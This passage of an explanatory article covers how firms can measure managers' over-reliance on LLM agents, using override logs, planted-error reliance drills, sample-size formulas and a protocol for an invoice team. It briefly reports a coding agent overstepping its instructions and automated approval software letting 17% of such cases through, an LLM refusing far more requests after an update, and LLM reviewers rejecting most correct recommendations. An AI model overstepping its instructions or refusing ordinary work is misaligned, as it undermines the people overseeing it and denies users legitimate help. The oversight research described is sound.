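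The treatment period lasted 17 days, and Alibaba gave the agent to everyone the day after it ended. A firm that wants to know whether managers grow complacent needs to withhold the agent from some of them for months.

Averages from a roll-out can also hide opposite effects. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom received a business assistant built on GPT-4. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they report no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they put into practice.

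Reviewing managers also choose among recommendations, so the result is a reason to record each manager's accuracy before introducing the agent. It doesn't show that weak managers will be harmed, because the entrepreneurs were seeking advice on open-ended problems and nobody had established which advice was wrong.

### Why override logs mislead

Most firms already have a log of every recommendation that a manager approved, changed or rejected. It costs nothing to collect and may cover years of work, but it has two serious faults: managers choose which cases to override, and nobody sees what would have happened if they had followed the recommendation instead.

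Managers choose which recommendations to override, so comparing outcomes in the log can give a misleading estimate of the effect of overriding. Suppose an agent recommends waiting for late orders, and managers sometimes cancel and buy elsewhere because they suspect that a supplier is in trouble. In the log, the goods arrive nine days late on average when a manager overrides the agent and four days late when the manager follows it. If the cancelled orders would have arrived 12 days late on average, overriding meant that the goods arrived three days sooner, even though the log shows a delay five days longer for overridden recommendations.

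Randomisation can reveal the missing figure. Each time a manager proposes a cancellation, a coin toss decides whether the firm cancels the order or waits. Both groups then contain only orders that a manager wanted to cancel, so the comparison between nine days and 12 is fair. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used this approach in two field experiments that varied whether managers' proposed price changes took effect. The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries.

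The firm can also randomise the advice, by hiding the agent's recommendation on half of the orders and comparing the results for all the orders in each half. This measures what the advice is worth, whereas blocking overrides measures what the overrides are worth. (Randomising which option the agent favours, as in the farming-cooperative trial, measures its influence.)

A firm should not decide at random whether to make a payment that its manager believes is fraudulent. For invoices, it can use an audit instead, because an auditor can work out whether the rejected option was right. The audit has to include recommendations that the manager accepted. In 31 of the invoice manager's 42 mistakes, the manager accepted a wrong recommendation, and an auditor who checked only overrides would miss all 31.

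Complaints are an unreliable way to count errors, because suppliers complain when a firm holds their money but seldom when it pays them too much. The manager made 12 wrongful payments and 30 needless holds. If complaints reveal nine in ten needless holds but only a quarter of wrongful payments, the firm will know of 27 holds and three payments. Using the earlier costs of €150 per needless hold and €4,000 per wrongful payment, it will estimate its losses at €16,050 instead of the actual €52,500, and it may tell the manager to approve more payments.

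Retailers studied overrides well before LLM agents appeared. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* (2021) examined how managers at the fashion chain Zara departed from recommended clearance prices. The data covered seven clearance campaigns, according to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that adherence rose after small changes to the information on managers' screens, without structural changes to the price calculations. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers delayed orders that a stock system recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't recommend.

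Neither result shows that the managers were wrong, because adherence doesn't measure profit. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* tested how letting merchants override the system affected profits at a car-parts retailer. These older systems recommended a price or a quantity. An LLM agent also gives arguments for its recommendation, so a firm shouldn't expect the same override rates.

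Logs from LLM agents have the same faults. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests. The log doesn't show how many of the requests were harmful, so we can't tell whether users accept too many. A 93% rate would be reasonable if hardly any were harmful, but alarming if a fifth were.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*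 describes the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Both descriptions fit, but neither shows whether experience makes people better overseers. People who reach 750 sessions may have liked the agent from the start, or may give it different work. The number of interruptions also doesn't measure how many errors people caught. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

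Selection can also distort tests built from logs. To test software that approves actions in place of the user, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The software let 17% of them through. But the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out actions that nobody noticed. The software might do worse on those.

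### Reliance drills

Planting errors in live work avoids the selection problem, because researchers decide which recommendations are wrong. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations do this routinely. It compares these reliance drills to phishing tests, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them.

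In one example, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients. About once in a thousand emails, the AI deliberately inserts a small but medically important mistake. If the doctor tries to send the email, the system blocks it and tells the doctor what was wrong. Doctors can suspend these drills when a patient needs an urgent answer.

Hunter and colleagues set out five steps: choose the mistake, assess the risk, run the drill, check for unintended harm, and correct any over-reliance. They would start with a warning and move to training only if the problem continues. If a false recommendation could be catastrophic, as in nuclear weapons control, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

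A drill in one of every thousand emails may work as a reminder, but it is too rare to measure one person's catch rate well. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would see one every four working weeks, or about a dozen a year. Someone who caught 6 of 12 mistakes could have a true catch rate anywhere from roughly 20% to 80%.

A manager who rejects everything will pass every drill, so the firm also has to count rejections of correct recommendations. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, so failing a drill doesn't prove over-reliance. Of the 40 cases the agent got wrong, the invoice manager would have got 16 wrong without any advice. Researchers can distinguish over-reliance from such errors by giving the same cases to comparable colleagues without a recommendation.

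Hunter and colleagues have the organisation alter the advice discreetly and don't discuss consent. A firm should address consent, because employees can't easily refuse to take part in their employer's experiment. It can tell managers beforehand that some recommendations over the next two months will contain deliberate mistakes, without saying which, and let them opt out without penalty. It should also promise not to use individual results in appraisals. Managers who have been warned will probably check more carefully for a while. The firm can estimate that effect by comparing how often they open delivery records in the weeks before and after the warning.

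If a manager approves a planted payment, the software should send it to a holding list and never to the bank. The safeguards also have to cover other actions, because a manager who suspects a mistake might phone the supplier or escalate the case to purchasing. Somebody in purchasing therefore needs a list of the planted cases, and somebody has to process the real invoice correctly the same day.

Debriefing explains which recommendations were false and why. Hunter and colleagues also want it to keep managers from distrusting everything. They warn that drills could make staff anxious, or drive them to AI tools that the firm doesn't monitor. Immediate feedback is best for training people, but it changes how they handle the next planted error. A study of ordinary behaviour therefore has to leave debriefing until the end, which is acceptable only if interception is reliable.

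We don't yet know whether drills reduce over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. They also suggest a fourth group that would get the drills' planted mistakes but no feedback, to test whether the feedback matters.

### How many managers a study needs

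Suppose managers accept 60% of wrong recommendations, and the firm hopes that a new screen will cut this to 45%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each arm of the study (the old screen and the new one) needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

decisions on wrong recommendations. That is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170.

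This assumes that the decisions are independent, but ten decisions by one manager aren't. A careless manager will miss most of the errors, and a careful one will catch most of them. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between managers. If each manager sees m planted errors, the number of decisions has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

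If each manager reviews ten planted errors and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so each arm needs 476 decisions, or 48 managers. Each additional error planted per manager reduces the number of managers needed by a smaller amount.

| Planted errors per manager | Decisions per arm | Managers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 5 | 306 | 62 |
| 10 | 476 | 48 |
| 40 | 1,496 | 38 |

Each arm needs at least 34 managers at this correlation, however many errors each manager sees. With ten errors per manager, an arm needs 25 managers if ρ is 0.05 and 79 if it is 0.4, so ρ is worth estimating in a pilot.

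Without planted errors, the study would have to be far larger. If the agent is wrong on 2% of invoices, each arm would need 23,800 invoices to yield 476 wrong recommendations, and an auditor would have to find them.

Few firms have 96 accounts managers. A smaller firm can have each manager use both screens, with half starting on the old one and half on the new. Stable differences between managers then cancel out, because each manager is compared with themselves. If the new screen helps everyone about equally, the firm needs 170 × (1 − 0.2) / 10, or about 14 managers in total, each seeing ten planted errors with each screen. Sixteen would be safer, because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed in small groups. This design doesn't suit tests of training, because managers who are trained first can't unlearn it before the second half.

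### What can go wrong during the study

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had tested how LLMs affect people's performance. The studies had a median of 110 participants and covered subjects such as biological risk, software engineering and medicine, but several of the problems the practitioners described would also arise in an accounts department.

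The model can change partway through a study. A practitioner described an LLM that began refusing far more requests after an update, when the version the study had planned to use was no longer available. If an update reaches both arms at once, the comparison between them stays fair, but the result combines the effects of two versions of the agent. If it reaches one arm first, the effects of the update and the new screen become hard to separate. The firm should ask its vendor to keep the same version for the whole study, and record the version with every recommendation in case the vendor doesn't.

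A manager who spots a planted error might also tell the whole office to check delivery quantities. Managers with the old screen would then improve too, making the new screen look less useful than it is. Randomising whole offices instead of individuals reduces this problem, but it requires more managers because people in the same office tend to behave alike. Using several kinds of error also helps, since a warning about delivery quantities won't help managers spot a changed bank account.

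Paskov and colleagues distinguish such leaks from contamination, in which people in the comparison group use AI anyway. For example, a manager still waiting for the firm's agent might paste invoices into a chatbot. The practitioners suggest an amnesty after the study, so that people can admit this without penalty and researchers can account for it.

Managers will know whether they have an AI agent or a new screen, and their expectations may change how they work. Researchers can still hide the assignment from the auditor. Being observed may also make managers in both arms more careful, so the difference between the arms is more trustworthy than either rate alone. If managers accept 45% of wrong recommendations during the study, they may accept more once the researchers leave.

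### Simulated managers

Replacing the managers with an LLM would be cheap and would avoid most of these problems. In Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), *From Questions to Decisions*, an LLM agent drew up plans such as delivery routes. An operator, who knew facts missing from the agent's records, answered its questions and accepted or rejected its plans. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions, and the researchers then gave the role to an LLM with a simple prompt.

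When the agent proposed a wrong plan, people often said only that it was wrong, or gave a hint. In 43% of replies, they left out the fact that would correct the plan, compared with 7% for the LLM simulator. An agent tested with the LLM therefore gets far more help correcting its mistakes than people would give it. Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a better simulator. It left out the fact in 48% of replies and roughly halved the average difference from people across 11 measures.

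Even the better simulator isn't ready to replace a reviewing manager. A study of oversight needs to reproduce how people overlook mistakes, but the sessions contain little evidence of this because the study's software checked each plan for the human operators.

LLMs that review work may make the opposite mistake to people and reject too much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The LLMs caught at least 99% of planted errors, whereas the managers in the organisation-chart experiment caught about 41%. But the model most prone to false alarms also rejected 58% of correct recommendations, and 96% when they came with a detailed account of the checks behind them. The two most advanced models were much steadier. The tasks were easier than reviewing a budget, because the evidence against each error was always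 on the screen. Still, a firm that tested its procedure on LLMs like these might underestimate how many errors its managers would miss.

Simulations may also lead the firm to recruit too few managers. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine experiments on business decisions with LLMs in place of people. The models often reproduced the direction of an effect but not the spread of human answers. They were older models without extended reasoning, so newer ones may do better. If simulated managers are too alike, though, ρ will look too small. A firm that plans for a ρ of 0.05 when the true value is 0.2 will recruit 25 managers per arm instead of the 48 it needs.

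Rehearsing the study with simulated managers can expose a broken link, an ambiguous instruction or a planted error that the documents don't contradict, before a real manager wastes time on it.

### A protocol for the invoice team

Suppose the firm has 16 accounts managers and wants to know whether showing the delivered quantity beside the billed one reduces the share of wrong recommendations they accept.

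1. **Fix the question and the rules.** Write down the main measure, which is the share of planted errors accepted, and the others: right recommendations rejected, the cost of mistakes, and time-to-action. Decide how to count escalations and partly corrected amounts. Set the standard for adopting the screen, for example that it lowers acceptance of wrong advice and raises rejection of right advice by no more than two percentage points.

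2. **Get the managers' consent.** Explain that some recommendations will be deliberately wrong, who will see individual results, and how to opt out.

3. **Run the agent silently for a month.** Audit a random sample of invoices, repair the faults that the audit reveals, and keep a list of the agent's real mistakes. Suppose the repaired agent is wrong on 2% of invoices.

4. **Prepare 20 planted errors for each manager.** Model them on the agent's real mistakes, and include duplicates and changed bank details as well as short deliveries. Ask two experienced colleagues outside the study to solve each case without the agent, and drop any that neither can solve. Rehearse the whole procedure with simulated managers.

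5. **Freeze the agent and draw lots.** Eight managers start with the old screen and eight with the new one, and they swap after 200 recommendations. Each batch of 200 contains ten planted errors in random positions. This makes errors more common than they normally are, so managers will probably catch a larger share than in ordinary work.

6. **Intercept every planted error.** Send approved ones to a holding list, and have a named person process the real invoices the same day. Stop planting errors if the department falls behind or a supplier urgently needs paying.

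7. **Record how managers review.** Log which documents they open and when each recommendation arrives, gets a decision and takes effect. After a random tenth of the invoices, ask how likely the recommendation was to be right.

8. **Audit the ordinary invoices too.** The auditor, who doesn't know which screen the manager used, checks every rejection and a random tenth of the approvals. Each audited approval then counts ten times in the totals. If managers reject about 7% of recommendations, this comes to roughly 1,000 invoices.

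9. **Debrief everyone.** Show managers the errors they missed and the right recommendations they rejected, and ask whether anyone worked out which cases were planted or warned a colleague.

10. **Analyse the results by manager.** Calculate each manager's change between screens, then the average change and its 95% interval. Check whether managers who began with the new screen kept opening delivery records after they lost it, which would make the screen look less effective than it is.

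11. **Test again after six months, and after any major update to the agent.** Use new errors, because managers will remember the pumps.
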